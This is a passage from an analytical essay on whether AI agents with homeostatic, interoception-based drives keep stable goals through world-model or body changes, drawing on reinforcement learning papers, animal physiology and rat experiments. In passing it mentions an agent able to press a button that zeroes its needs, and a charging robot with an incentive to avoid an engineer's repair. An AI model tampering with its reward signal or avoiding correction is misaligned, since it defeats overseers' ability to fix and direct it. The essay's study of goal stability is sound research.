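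A more recent experiment has the same weakness, but worse. Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, then roughly tripled gravity and doubled the pole's mass after 500 episodes. His agent has a signal called stress, a running average of how much worse things have gone than it predicted, which can multiply its learning rate by up to six. The agent with stress recovered in 45 episodes, and the standard agent never did. But by then the standard agent's learning rate had decayed to 0.00001, about 180 times lower than the other agent's 0.0018, so it could hardly have learned anything. Tiwari also reports that another rival took more than 800 episodes to recover, although the runs lasted only 500 episodes after the change, so I wouldn't put much weight on these numbers. Stress here also measures errors in learning, which is very different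 from sensing a low battery or hunger.

### When food stops being food

The agents in newer work on homeostatic reinforcement learning are more like the charging robot, because they have bodies with needs and have to learn what satisfies them. The older work reported successes, but this newer work includes a clear failure.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal to walk around and eat. It needs two nutrients, red and blue, and dies if the level of either goes too far above or below its setpoint. Its reward is essentially Keramati and Gutkin's fall in drive, with small deductions for bad posture and effort. During training, red balls contained only red nutrient and blue balls only blue, and the animal learned to pick the colour it was short of.

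Yoshida and colleagues then froze the network, so it could no longer learn, and gave every ball the same mixture of nutrients whatever its colour. They were copying a method biologists use to study how animals compromise between nutrients, so adaptation wasn't their main subject. When the mixture was mostly red nutrient, the animals ate more of it than the theoretical prediction. Yoshida and colleagues think the animals were short of blue nutrient and kept collecting blue balls, as they had in training, while the red nutrient accumulated.

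The animal's behaviour now worked against its drive. For illustration, suppose an animal is 0.3 above its target for red nutrient and 0.3 below its target for blue. Under the paper's reward formula, eating a blue ball like those in training earns it 5 points. If the ball is instead 80% red nutrient and 20% blue, the animal loses about 4.3 points. The internal readings and the drive were still accurate, and the reward for every one of these meals would have been negative. But the frozen network couldn't learn from the reward, so the animal kept eating.

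I think this is the most useful result for judging the stability argument, although it is a side remark and its explanation is tentative. A drive can keep its meaning while the behaviour built on it goes wrong, so a stable drive only helps if learning continues. The metabolism didn't need to learn because its one rule stayed correct, but the four-legged animal had to know what each ball contained, and that knowledge went out of date.

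Yoshida and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning when it meets a new situation, as insects do when they spend a few hours with unfamiliar food. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* proposes combining homeostasis with meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many situations so that it can adapt quickly to new ones, but the paper only discusses a hypothetical architecture. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent guided only by interoception learns where the resources are in an unknown environment. This tests learning an environment for the first time, which is easier than unlearning a familiar one.

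Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, did leave learning switched on. Their agent lives on a six-by-six grid with two food tiles and two water tiles, and has to survive for 60 steps. Its readings of its hunger, thirst and need for air are noisy, and it can't make them all accurate at once. One version spreads its attention evenly, so each reading is right 65% of the time. The other works out which need is probably most urgent and reads that one with 90% accuracy, which lowers accuracy for the others to about 57%.

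In a stable world, the agent that attended to its most urgent need survived 41.4% of trials, while the even-handed agent survived 19.9%. An agent that attended to its *least* urgent need did worse than both, so treating needs unevenly doesn't by itself explain the advantage. Grimbly and colleagues then gave each food tile some chance of becoming poisonous whenever an agent stepped onto it, and a poisonous tile stayed that way until the end of the trial.

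| Chance of food turning to poison | Survival, attention to most urgent need | Survival, even attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 55.7% | 22.2% |
| middle rate | 26.5% | 14.2% |
| 0.10 | 8.4% | 4.3% |

(These runs used three layouts where the main comparison used eleven, which is probably why survival at the lowest rate is higher than in the stable world.)

The attentive agent still survives about twice as often, but the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to 4, and at the fastest rate both agents nearly always die. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because there are only two food tiles and no way to restore them. Once both have turned to poison, an agent will starve whatever it attends to. An agent that forages more also triggers more poisonings.

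Grimbly and colleagues explain the advantage in almost the same terms as the stability argument. The agent directs its attention using its belief about its body, which "updates independently of the world model", so a wrong map of the grid doesn't affect its sense of what it needs. I think that's partly right. The agent starts with fixed knowledge of how its body changes over time, but it has to learn what its body readings mean, so its sense of need does depend on a learned model. Grimbly and colleagues say that the method assumes this belief is well calibrated and that they didn't test what happens when it isn't.

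They also call the even-handed agent "body-signal-free", which is misleading because it has the same needs, reads the same body channels and uses the same kind of planner as the other agent. The experiment therefore compares two ways of attending to internal signals, and can't show whether an agent with internal goals copes better than one with external goals.

In another test, Grimbly and colleagues made the agents' initial assumptions about their readings so rigid that new observations barely changed their beliefs. After the first few trials, the attentive agent survived 90.5% of the time and the even-handed agent never did. When the researchers withheld the sharper readings from the part of the attentive agent that makes plans, its survival rate fell to 2.3%, so sensing a need accurately was of almost no use unless the agent also used that information to plan.

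### Changing the world without changing the concepts

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts changes by which part of the problem they affect, such as how actions change the world, the sensor readings for a given state, or how the reward is calculated. Most of the experiments here are of the first kind, because the researchers changed how food or the body works, or how strong gravity is. Di Paolo's inverted vision is of the second kind, and the label swaps are closest to the third because they changed which answers count as correct.

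All of these are changes in the world or in the agent's connection to it. An ontological crisis can happen while the world stays the same, as the warehouse robot's did, and no agent in these experiments went through such a crisis. Grimbly and colleagues' agent has the most explicit world model, which uses the same list of positions, resources and body levels throughout, while learning changes the probabilities that connect them. The image classifier always has ten classes, even when the labels move between them. The metabolism has no world model to replace, and the light-seeking robots have no explicit one.

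The experiments are therefore weak evidence about ontological crises in particular. I still expect a drive that a fixed circuit computes from a gauge to survive one, but mainly because of how such a circuit works.

These experiments also don't fairly compare internal and external goals. A fair comparison would need two agents with the same body and the same ability to learn, differing only in whether the reward comes from an internal variable or from something outside. The metabolism, with its emulatory rule, comes closest, but none of its rules could learn. All of the agents also had accurate sensors that they couldn't tamper with, unlike the agent in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), which can press a button that sets its needs to zero.

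## Does the internal signal still stand for the same thing?

An old phone can show a full battery at breakfast and run out of power before lunch. The phone calculates the percentage the same way it did when it was new, but the battery has worn, so 100% now stands for much less energy.

The stability argument shows only that a change in the world model doesn't change how the drive is calculated. Whatever the charging robot comes to believe about docks and coils, a reading of 50 still gives it a drive of 900. But whether a reading of 50 still means a half-full battery depends on the battery and the gauge. If either changes, the same drive could correspond to a different amount of charge. Biologists have measured this problem in animals in some detail.

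### Reward for the taste of food

Keramati and Gutkin don't compute an animal's reward from what food does to its body, because digestion is too slow. Dopamine neurons, which they take to carry the learning signal, fire as soon as an animal gets unexpected food. In their model, the taste and smell of the food supply an estimate K̂ of its effect, and the reward is

r = D(H_t) − D(H_t + K̂)

The body changes by the real effect, K. The proof that seeking reward keeps an animal healthy holds only while K̂, the estimate of K, is unbiased, meaning right on average.

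Saccharin is sweet but has no calories, so K̂ is positive while K is zero. Suppose the charging robot's reward also relies on an estimate, and a dead dock looks like one that adds 20 points. At a charge of 50, the robot gets 800 for using the dead dock, the same as for using a working one. Its charge is still 50 afterwards, so it gets another 800 on every later visit. With accurate rewards and no discounting, a robot starting at 50 could collect at most 900 in total. Here, each reward is calculated from the real charge before the visit and the estimated charge after it, so the total has no upper limit.

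Keramati and Gutkin use the same idea to explain an older experiment. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water, which they drank by mouth. Then the green key stopped working, and a new yellow key replaced it. The yellow key let one group drink water by mouth and sent the same amount through a tube into the stomachs of the other group. The animals that could drink soon switched to the yellow key, then pecked less as their thirst went away. The animals with the tube never switched, although the yellow key supplied the water their bodies lacked.

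Although the water they tasted made the animals work, the water delivered to the stomach also helped stop them from working for more. When the experimenters split the water between mouth and stomach in various proportions, the animals stopped after the same total amount.

Animals can still learn from water delivered to the stomach, however, when it is paired with a taste. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* notes that attempts to make animals work for stomach water alone have failed, but describes an experiment with two differently flavoured drinks. Each lick of one triggered an equal infusion of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other triggered an infusion of saline. Only the drink paired with water was rehydrating. The animals couldn't tell this from the taste at first, but they learned it from the later changes in their fluid balance.

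Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, model this kind of correction. They start from an odd fact about rats that are short of sodium, which is that they drink lithium chloride as readily as ordinary salt. The taste fibres that respond to sodium also respond to lithium. They don't respond to potassium, and the rats mostly leave potassium chloride alone. In the model, each drink moves the estimate a fraction ε of the way towards the real effect:

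K̂_new = K̂_old + ε(K − K̂_old)

How well this works depends on what else is available to drink. When the simulated rats could choose between sodium and potassium, they learned the true value of a lick of sodium. When they had only lithium, the estimate fell almost to zero and they largely stopped drinking it. But when they had both sodium and lithium, the estimate settled at about half the true value, because two drinks with one taste have to share one estimate. More experience doesn't fix this. The simulated rats keep underrating the salt they need and overrating the lithium, and they take longer to satisfy their need. (Lithium also makes real rats ill, but sodium is the only internal variable in the model.)

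The correction rule also requires K, so a signal slower than taste has to register the drink's actual effect on the body. The quick estimate keeps its meaning only as long as this slower signal continues to correct it.

### Hunger that fades before the first bite

Until about 2015, most biologists thought that hunger neurons tracked the body's actual state. If so, the estimate would affect only the reward, not hunger itself. The best-known of these neurons are the AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus, which become active when an animal is short of energy. Stimulating them makes even a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. They were thought to monitor hormones and nutrients in the blood and to become less active gradually as a meal took effect.

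In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded these neurons in freely moving mice through an optical fibre. When the mice got a pellet of chow after a night without food, the neurons' activity dropped within seconds. On average, 96% of the drop came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect. Caged peanut butter, which the mice could see and smell but not eat, also reduced the activity, though somewhat less.

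When the researchers took the chow away after two minutes and the meal didn't happen, the signal recovered, although this took over ten times as long as the drop. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons anticipate the effect of a meal based on how rich the food is, whether the mouse can get at it and how hungry the mouse is.

If a mouse's hunger signal has mostly gone before the meal, it is unclear why the mouse eats at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that mice learn that hunger comes back if they find food and don't eat it. This fits with *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), which reports that mice avoid having these neurons activated. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* gives nearly the opposite explanation. Biologists can predict fairly well what raises and lowers this signal, but they don't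 agree on how it makes an animal eat.

*Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) separates the early drop, a fast and brief response to the sight and smell of food, from a slower, lasting response that depends on calories. The slower response seems to train the fast one. In *Metabolic sensing in AgRP neurons integrates homeostatic state with dopamine signalling*, normal mice showed a bigger drop each time they encountered a new peanut butter treat. Mice whose AgRP neurons had impaired metabolic sensing showed a normal drop the first time, but it didn't grow after that. This is roughly what you'd expect if K̂ had lost its source of corrections.

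False signals can still affect behavior. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* reports that activating AgRP neurons made well-fed mice consume saccharin. The mice didn't need energy and saccharin gave them none, so neither the drive nor the reward matched the body's energy state.

### Thirst and cold metal

Thirst neurons also change their activity before the body's state changes, but it takes more to trigger the change. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded from the subfornical organ, a small brain region that monitors the blood. Its thirst neurons became very active when mice went without water overnight. When the mice could drink again, the activity fell within a minute, and they stopped drinking when it returned to normal. Their blood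 hadn't changed even after five minutes.

The researchers then tried to find out what the neurons were responding to:

| What the mouse got | Effect on thirst neurons |
| --- | --- |
| the sight of water it couldn't drink | none |
| a cue that had come before water in training | none |
| several hundred licks at an empty bottle | none |
| water | rapid and lasting drop |
| strong salt water | the same drop at first, reversed after about a minute |
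| cold, dry metal in the mouth | rapid drop |
| the same metal at room temperature | none |

Cold metal can quiet thirst without supplying water, much as saccharin tastes sweet without supplying calories. Zimmerman and colleagues think this effect explains why thirsty rodents lick cold metal and why people find ice chips refreshing. The salt water result shows that the body checks this early signal, since something further down, perhaps a sensor in the gullet or stomach, detects within about a minute that the drink won't help.

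Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, found that much of the mouth's effect on the thirst neurons is learned rather than innate. Sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but doesn't absorb the water, quietened these neurons for tens of minutes, in proportion to how much the animal drank. The effect wore off after repeated sham drinking, apparently because the animals had learned that drinking no longer led to rehydration.

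This is a problem for the stability argument, which assumed that the hypothalamus is a fixed circuit. A mouse's hunger and thirst signals change when the mouse learns something about food or water, even if its body stays the same. In terms of the robot example, part of the animal's drive is defined over an estimate. The problem is limited, though, because the learned part covers narrow facts, such as what usually follows water in the mouth, rather than a whole theory of the world, and the body's slower signals keep correcting it.

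### Breathing follows the wrong gas

The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, although it feels like a response to a lack of oxygen. Sensors in the brainstem respond to the acidity that carbon dioxide causes. Other sensors, in the arteries of the neck, respond to oxygen, but they add little to the urge until oxygen has fallen a long way. Relying on carbon dioxide works well in ordinary air because the body produces it as it uses up oxygen, and a breath corrects both.

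Carbon dioxide and oxygen levels stop moving together when a swimmer breathes hard before a dive. Hard breathing flushes out carbon dioxide but adds hardly any oxygen, since the blood was already nearly full of it. The swimmer feels comfortable for longer under water and may pass out before feeling a strong need to breathe. Someone who walks into a room full of nitrogen is in similar danger, because they still breathe out carbon dioxide normally and may collapse with almost no warning.

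Saccharin produces a false estimate, but the swimmer's sensors measure carbon dioxide accurately. The swimmer passes out because carbon dioxide has stopped being a good guide to oxygen, and even perfect carbon dioxide sensors wouldn't prevent that. So checking an agent's sensors against the variable they measure isn't enough. You also need to know what regulating that variable was meant to achieve.

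### How much of a bodily feeling is inference?

The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Lisa Feldman Barrett think that inference goes much further than the taste of food. They hold that the brain constantly predicts the body's signals and compares the predictions with what arrives. On this view, called interoceptive inference, a bodily feeling reflects the brain's best explanation of the signals, not just the signals themselves. Barrett adds that the predictions draw on learned concepts, so a racing heart can feel like fear in one situation and excitement in another. Maimon and colleagues mention interoceptive inference as an advance on the idea that interoception is passive.

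A simple version of the calculation is

estimate = prediction + k · (reading − prediction)

where k is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the reading seems more reliable. Suppose the charging robot has just docked and predicts a charge of 70, but its gauge reads 50. With k = 0.5 the estimate is 60 and the drive is 400. The reading alone would give 900, and the prediction alone would give 100.

The formula also shows how much a new world model can disturb the drive. If the new model shifts the prediction by 10 points, the estimate shifts by 10(1 − k). At k = 1 the world model has no influence, so the stability argument applies in full. The model's influence grows as k falls, until at k = 0 the estimate doesn't depend on the gauge at all. So if Seth and Barrett are right, how far the stability argument applies to a particular bodily feeling depends on how large k is for that feeling.

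The sham drinking results support them, and Liu and colleagues describe thirst quenching as a learned prediction of a future bodily state. But other evidence suggests that much of what an animal knows doesn't affect the feeling. A thirsty mouse that sees water, or a cue for water, presumably expects to drink soon, but its thirst neurons don't respond. Breathing is an even clearer case. People who inhale extra carbon dioxide feel short of breath even when they have plenty of oxygen and know they are safe, and knowing that a room is full of nitrogen doesn't make someone feel suffocated, so k must be close to 1 for carbon dioxide.

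Supporters of interoceptive inference can account for all this by saying that the brain trusts some signals far more than others. That's reasonable, but it makes the general theory hard to test, because nearly any result fits some value of k unless the theory fixes k in advance. The mouse recordings also measure neural activity, and nobody knows how closely that matches what a mouse feels. The evidence supports the modest claim that some bodily signals include learned predictions about the near future, but it doesn't show that hunger or breathlessness depends on an animal's whole picture of the world.

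### When the agent's own body changes

In the cases so far, the body stayed the same but its surroundings were misleading. Engineers can also change a robot's body. For example, a robot that lasts for years will probably get a few new sensors.

Such changes are hard for the robot to reason about because it is part of the world it models. Demski and Garrabrant describe a proposal in which an agent keeps what it knows by introspection separate from its model of the universe, and connects the two with a "bridging hypothesis". The charging robot knows by introspection that the number is 50. Its world model contains a battery, some wires and a chip. Its bridging hypothesis is that the number comes from the chip, which measures the battery. If the robot revises this hypothesis, it changes what it believes the number measures, even though the number and its score stay the same.

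**A recalibrated gauge.** Suppose the gauge reads 10 points too high, so it shows 80 when the true charge is 70, and the drive is 0. When an engineer corrects it, the reading falls to 70 and the drive rises to 100, so the robot gets a reward of −100 for the repair. The reading is then accurate again, and the robot charges to a true 80. But a robot that plans ahead and cares about the reading has a small reason to avoid the engineer. A designer who anticipates this can remove that reason by switching off the reward during repairs.

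Once a second battery is installed in a robot, Maimon and colleagues would count its charge as an internal variable, because they treat anything inside a part of the robot as inside the robot. They would count the charge as interoceptive only if one part of the robot monitors it and another has the function of regulating it. Without a gauge, the new battery's charge would be internal but not interoceptive.

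Suppose the charging robot gets a second battery of the same size. Both batteries now power the motors and charge at the dock, but the gauge still measures only the old one. Each battery holds 50 units. The designers chose 80 as the setpoint because the robot's nightly round of the building, including the trip back to the dock, used 80 units. The robot is heavier now, so the same round uses 110. What should the robot do?

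| What the robot stays faithful to | Current value | Target | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the reading | 50 | 80 | charge until the gauge shows 80, by which time the batteries hold 160 |
| the variable, taken as the charge stored in the robot | 100 | 80 | don't charge, since it has 20 units too many |
| the function, which is to finish the round and get back | 100 | 110 | charge 10 more units |

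A robot faithful to the variable does the worst, because it may set off with 80 units and stop in the building, 30 units short. A robot faithful to the reading gets home easily, but only by luck. If the technicians had disconnected the old battery and left the gauge on it, the gauge could have kept showing 80 while the new battery ran flat.

The middle row also depends on which charge the variable refers to. With one battery, "the charge in the robot" and "the charge in this battery" were the same quantity, so nobody had to choose between them. If the variable refers to the charge in the old battery, the first two verdicts agree.

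**A copied body.** Suppose engineers copy the robot's software into a second, identical robot. A goal written as "keep the robot's charge at 80" becomes ambiguous, because the world model now contains two robots. A drive based on the internal signal avoids this ambiguity, since each program reads the gauge it is connected to. But the ambiguity can return when the robot plans. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent with a copy running the same code might think it controls both bodies or only one, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself. If the robot draws the boundary around both bodies, it has to maintain two charges but can read only one of them.

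**A virtual body.** If the engineers run the same software in a simulator, the gauge reads a simulated battery. In some simulators the robot stops when this battery is empty, so the charge matters as it did before. In others the robot keeps moving at zero. The reading is then accurate and the variable exists, at least as a number in the simulator, but the charge no longer has its function. Maimon and colleagues allow an interoceptive variable to have a range outside which the system's "life" is in danger, and this variable no longer has such a range. Kiefer doubts whether a digital agent can have real homeostatic motivation. This doubt fits the second kind of simulator well, but it fits the first less well because the program there does halt.

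### What does a reading represent?

The three verdicts about the second battery depend on different assumptions about what the gauge reading represents. Two philosophical accounts of representation are especially useful here.

Fred Dretske started from natural signs, such as tree rings, which indicate a tree's age because their number depends on it. A natural sign can't be wrong, because if the dependence breaks down, it stops indicating. So in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) Dretske added that a state represents something when it has the job of indicating it, and can then fail at that job. The people who make and use an instrument, such as a fuel gauge, give it its job. In an animal that learns, an internal state gets its job when it comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates.

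In "Biosemantics" (1989), Ruth Millikan calls whatever uses a signal its consumer. She argues that the signal represents the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains past successes.

Dretske and Millikan both discussed a bacterium that has tiny magnets inside it and can't tolerate much oxygen. In northern seas, the magnets pull it towards magnetic north, which is also downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface. If you hold a bar magnet above it, it swims up and dies. Its magnets were wrong if they represent the direction of water with little oxygen, but right if they represent the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske thought that the facts about such a simple organism might not settle which they represent. Millikan chose the low-oxygen water, because swimming only helps the bacterium if it leads to safe water, and magnetic fields are of no use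 to it in themselves.

The swimmer's case is similar. The brainstem sensors did their job if that job is to indicate carbon dioxide. But breathing presumably needs the signal to mean something like "the blood has enough oxygen", which was false when the swimmer passed out. With saccharin, too, the taste receptor correctly detects something sweet, but the digestive system needed calories, and saccharin provides almost none.

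On Dretske's account, we would check the robot's design documents to find out what the gauge is supposed to measure. If its job is to measure the charge in the old battery, it is still working properly, and the robot's error lies elsewhere. If the documents specify only "battery charge", that could mean either the old battery's charge or the total charge. The robot's training can't show which is meant, because the two were always equal during training. The wiring is better evidence, because a second battery would never have moved the gauge, even during training. The gauge has therefore only ever indicated the charge in the old battery.

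On Millikan's account, what the reading represents depends on the docking routine, which uses it. The engineers kept that routine because robots that had it got back to the dock. So a reading of 50 represents that the robot is 30 units short of what it needs for the round. With two batteries this is partly right, because the robot does need more charge, but only 10 more units. This is close to the verdict from function, and it is probably the one most designers would want.

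To decide between the verdicts, you need to know what the gauge physically responds to, what its makers meant it to measure and why they kept the behaviour that depends on it. An engineer can usually find this out. It's harder to find out for an agent that learned its behaviour over many rounds of training, because several explanations of why the behaviour survived may fit the record equally well.

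Even a correct answer about what 50 represents wouldn't change what the robot does, since its circuit would still turn 50 into 900. The designer would have to build the answer in, which brings back the problem of translating goals. "Enough charge to finish the round and return to the dock" refers to rounds and docks, which belong to the robot's world model, so the robot would have to translate the goal if floor coils replaced docks. Of the three kinds of faithfulness, only faithfulness to the reading needs no translation.

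## Do the goals learned from a stable drive stay stable too?

A fixed circuit can score a reading only after it arrives, but a robot that plans has to choose before then. In principle, the robot could predict the reading at the end of every possible plan and run each prediction through the circuit. This is infeasible for plans with hundreds of steps, so a practical robot learns which things usually lead to reward and aims for those. A learned goal is a concept in the world model that an agent has come to pursue because reward followed it. For the charging robot, "dock" is a learned goal, and the stability argument covers only the drive from which it was learned.

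Byrnes thinks all of a brain's goals work like this, and that the same would be true of an AI built along similar lines. You can like something, such as football, only if you have a concept of it. You might enjoy a pattern you had never conceived of if you came across it, but you couldn't plan to bring it about.

### How a concept becomes a goal

Byrnes uses the term "credit assignment" for the process that attaches value to concepts. The fixed steering part of the brain sends out a reward, and whatever thought is active at that moment gets the credit. If you try a new kind of cake, the thought of eating that cake is active when the sweetness arrives, so the thought becomes attractive. This happens without anyone choosing it, and Byrnes describes the process as a dumb algorithm that a person can influence only in roundabout ways.

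Credit assignment can easily pick the wrong concept. Byrnes retells a story from Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose stomach fluttered during a date. She thought she was falling in love, but realised before the night was over that she was getting the flu. Her stomach really was in an unusual state, but the concept active at the time was her date, so she attributed the fluttering to that.

The timing of credit assignment matters a great deal. Suppose someone punches you in the back while you are thinking about a television programme you watched last night. Your attention has to move to the punch before your brain assigns credit for the pain, or you will come to dread the programme. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly gets this order right.

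Brains also have built-in biases about which causes they link to which effects. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea receives information about tastes but not about sounds. The brain also links nausea to whatever the animal tasted a few hours earlier, which is about how long bad food takes to make it ill.

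Finally, the first concept that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit. A simple rule from psychology, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, has this property:

new w_i = w_i + α · (r − Σ w_j)

Here w_i is the value of one active concept, Σ w_j is the total value of all the active concepts, r is the reward received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the charging robot always docks at a charge of 50 and gains 20 points, and every dock it has used is blue. The value of "blue dock" climbs to 800. Then the robot notices that a dock hums while current is flowing. "Blue dock" already predicts the full reward of 800, so the term in brackets is zero and the hum gets no value, although it is a much better sign of charging than the colour. Psychologists call this blocking.

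### When a learned goal splits

Now the robot's world model improves, and it learns that only some blue docks are chargers. The others are data terminals in the same shade of blue, and they don't charge anything. By luck, the robot has only ever used chargers.

The robot's drive hasn't changed. A reading of 50 still gives 900, a charger still earns the robot 800, and a terminal will earn it 0. But the robot had attached the 800 points of learned value to "blue dock", a concept it has now split in two.

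| What happens to the old value | Value of a charger | Value of a terminal | What the robot does at 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both new concepts inherit it | 800 | 800 | goes to the nearest blue device |
| both new concepts start from zero | 0 | 0 | has no learned reason to go to either |
| the robot predicts the reading at each device and scores that | 800 | 0 | goes to a charger |

A designer would want the third row, but the robot can know that terminals don't charge without having the matching value. Byrnes, for example, has never taken cocaine. He is confident from his reading that it would give him very intense feelings, yet the idea of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. People get addicted by using cocaine, not by reading about it, because credit assignment responds strongly to experience and hardly at all to hearsay.

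The second row describes one of the outcomes Byrnes worries about in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). An agent might replace a confused concept with better ones. The new concepts would start out neutral, so the agent might become indifferent to something it used to care about.

The first row is wrong, but experience can fix it. Suppose the nearest real charger is so far away that its value to the robot falls to 500. The robot tries the terminal next door, earns nothing, and lowers the terminal's value. With α at one half, that value drops to 400 after one visit, and the robot switches to the charger. With α at one tenth, the robot switches after five visits. These figures ignore the charge the robot wastes on the way.

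If the robot never distinguishes the two devices and uses them equally often, "blue dock" settles at around 400, which is wrong for both. The simulated rats of Duriez and colleagues had the same problem with sodium and lithium, which taste alike to them.

A split is harmless when both halves should have the same value. If the blue docks had come from two factories and all of them charged the robot, it could have kept the value of 800 for both kinds.

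Concepts can also merge. Suppose the robot values the lobby dock at 800 and the basement dock, where it once overheated, at −300. Then it learns that they are the same dock, which the staff wheel from place to place. The drive will score the next charge correctly, but until then it doesn't determine what value the merged concept should have. A concept can also stop referring to anything, as "dock" did when the robot's new model contained only coils in the floor. Byrnes gives ghosts as an example of a human concept with no real counterpart. Someone who spends years trying to appease a ghost and then stops believing in it is left with a goal that no longer applies to anything.

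### Rats that had to taste it again

To study how quickly an accurate drive can correct an outdated goal, psychologists have changed an animal's bodily state after it has learned what to do, then measured how long the change takes to affect the learned goal. None of these experiments reproduces an ontological crisis, because they change what the animal needs but not its concepts.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine did much of this work. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (1992), Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson gave 32 rats a flavoured sweet or starchy drink on three occasions. Half the rats got it when they were thirsty and half when they had just drunk all the water they wanted. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the same drink. Before the test, half of each group drank their fill of water. During the test,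 the lever did nothing for 30 minutes, so the rats had to rely on what they already knew.

| State when first tasting the drink | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| thirsty | thirsty | 53% |
| sated | thirsty | 66% |
| sated | sated | 40% |
| thirsty | sated | 107% |

The rats in the last row didn't need the drink, but they worked at least as hard for it as the thirsty rats did. They had only ever had it when thirsty, and they pressed as if it were still worth as much to them. The rats in the third row had learned what the drink was like when they didn't need it, and they pressed less. The percentages are rough because each group had only eight rats, but the difference between the third row and the rest was statistically reliable.

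Feedback seems to have corrected the mistake quickly. When the lever produced the drink again in another half-hour session, the group that had pressed at 107% fell to 77%, close to the 71% for the rats that had known from the start.

A second experiment tied the effect to particular actions. Each rat earned one drink by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain, and had tasted one of the drinks while sated. When Lopez and colleagues tested the rats sated, the rats cut back on the action that had earned that drink. Both actions took place in the same box, so the rats can't just have been less excited about being there.

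The same thing happens with other needs. Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to earn sugar water and food pellets, then made them thirsty. The rats favoured the action that had earned sugar water only if they had already consumed both rewards while thirsty. In 1979, Hendersen and Graham trained rats in a hot room to avoid a heat lamp. The rats kept avoiding the lamp when the room was cold and its heat would have been welcome, unless they had already felt that heat in the cold. Psychologists call this incentive learning. An animal has to experience an outcome in a given bodily state before that state changes how hard it works for the outcome.

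### Rats that changed at once

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) got a very different result. They worked with 12 rats that had never been short of salt. Each time a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube then squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

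The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the signals of severe sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the lever without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, though from a low base, because they had been avoiding it. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third one.

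The solution had always tasted disgusting to the rats. When they got it later that day, they licked their lips as they would for sugar. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever had lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again in between.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula that adds the body's state to what the animal has learned:

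value now = (learned value + log κ) + discounted value of what comes next

In the rat's usual state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. In sodium deficiency κ is much larger. If the salt lever's learned value is −2 and log κ is 5, its value rises to +3 with no new learning. The sugar lever's appeal didn't change, so κ can rise only for the salt lever. The rat's brain must therefore store something like "this lever means salt", not just "this lever is bad".

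### Why one goal changed and the other didn't

Byrnes compares the two results in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. On his account, the learning part of the brain makes two kinds of prediction. One is a general estimate of how good a plan is, trained on how similar plans have turned out. The other is specific, such as "salt is about to arrive", and goes to the fixed steering part, which checks it against what the body needs. The salt rats' steering part received the specific prediction, so it could respond to the new need immediately. The lever-pressing rats relied on the general estimate, which couldn't change without new experience.

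Delay may explain the difference. The salt arrived the moment the lever went back into the wall. The other rats had to press, walk to a food or drink dispenser and push open its flap, and Byrnes thinks that specific predictions fade over even a few seconds of distraction. One of Balleine's studies supports him. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever for food, but seldom opened the flap to get it. Being full had changed their goal when the food was right in front of them, but not when it was a few steps away.

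Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the melons on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. Byrnes added in January 2026 that he had oversimplified this, because after such an experience even the distant thought of watermelon can turn a person's stomach.

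Byrnes points out that the rats may instead have generalised from an earlier time when they were slightly short of salt and ate slightly salty food, though he doubts that this is the main reason. When other researchers used very dilute sugar water, rats adjusted to thirst at once, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had often drunk when thirsty.

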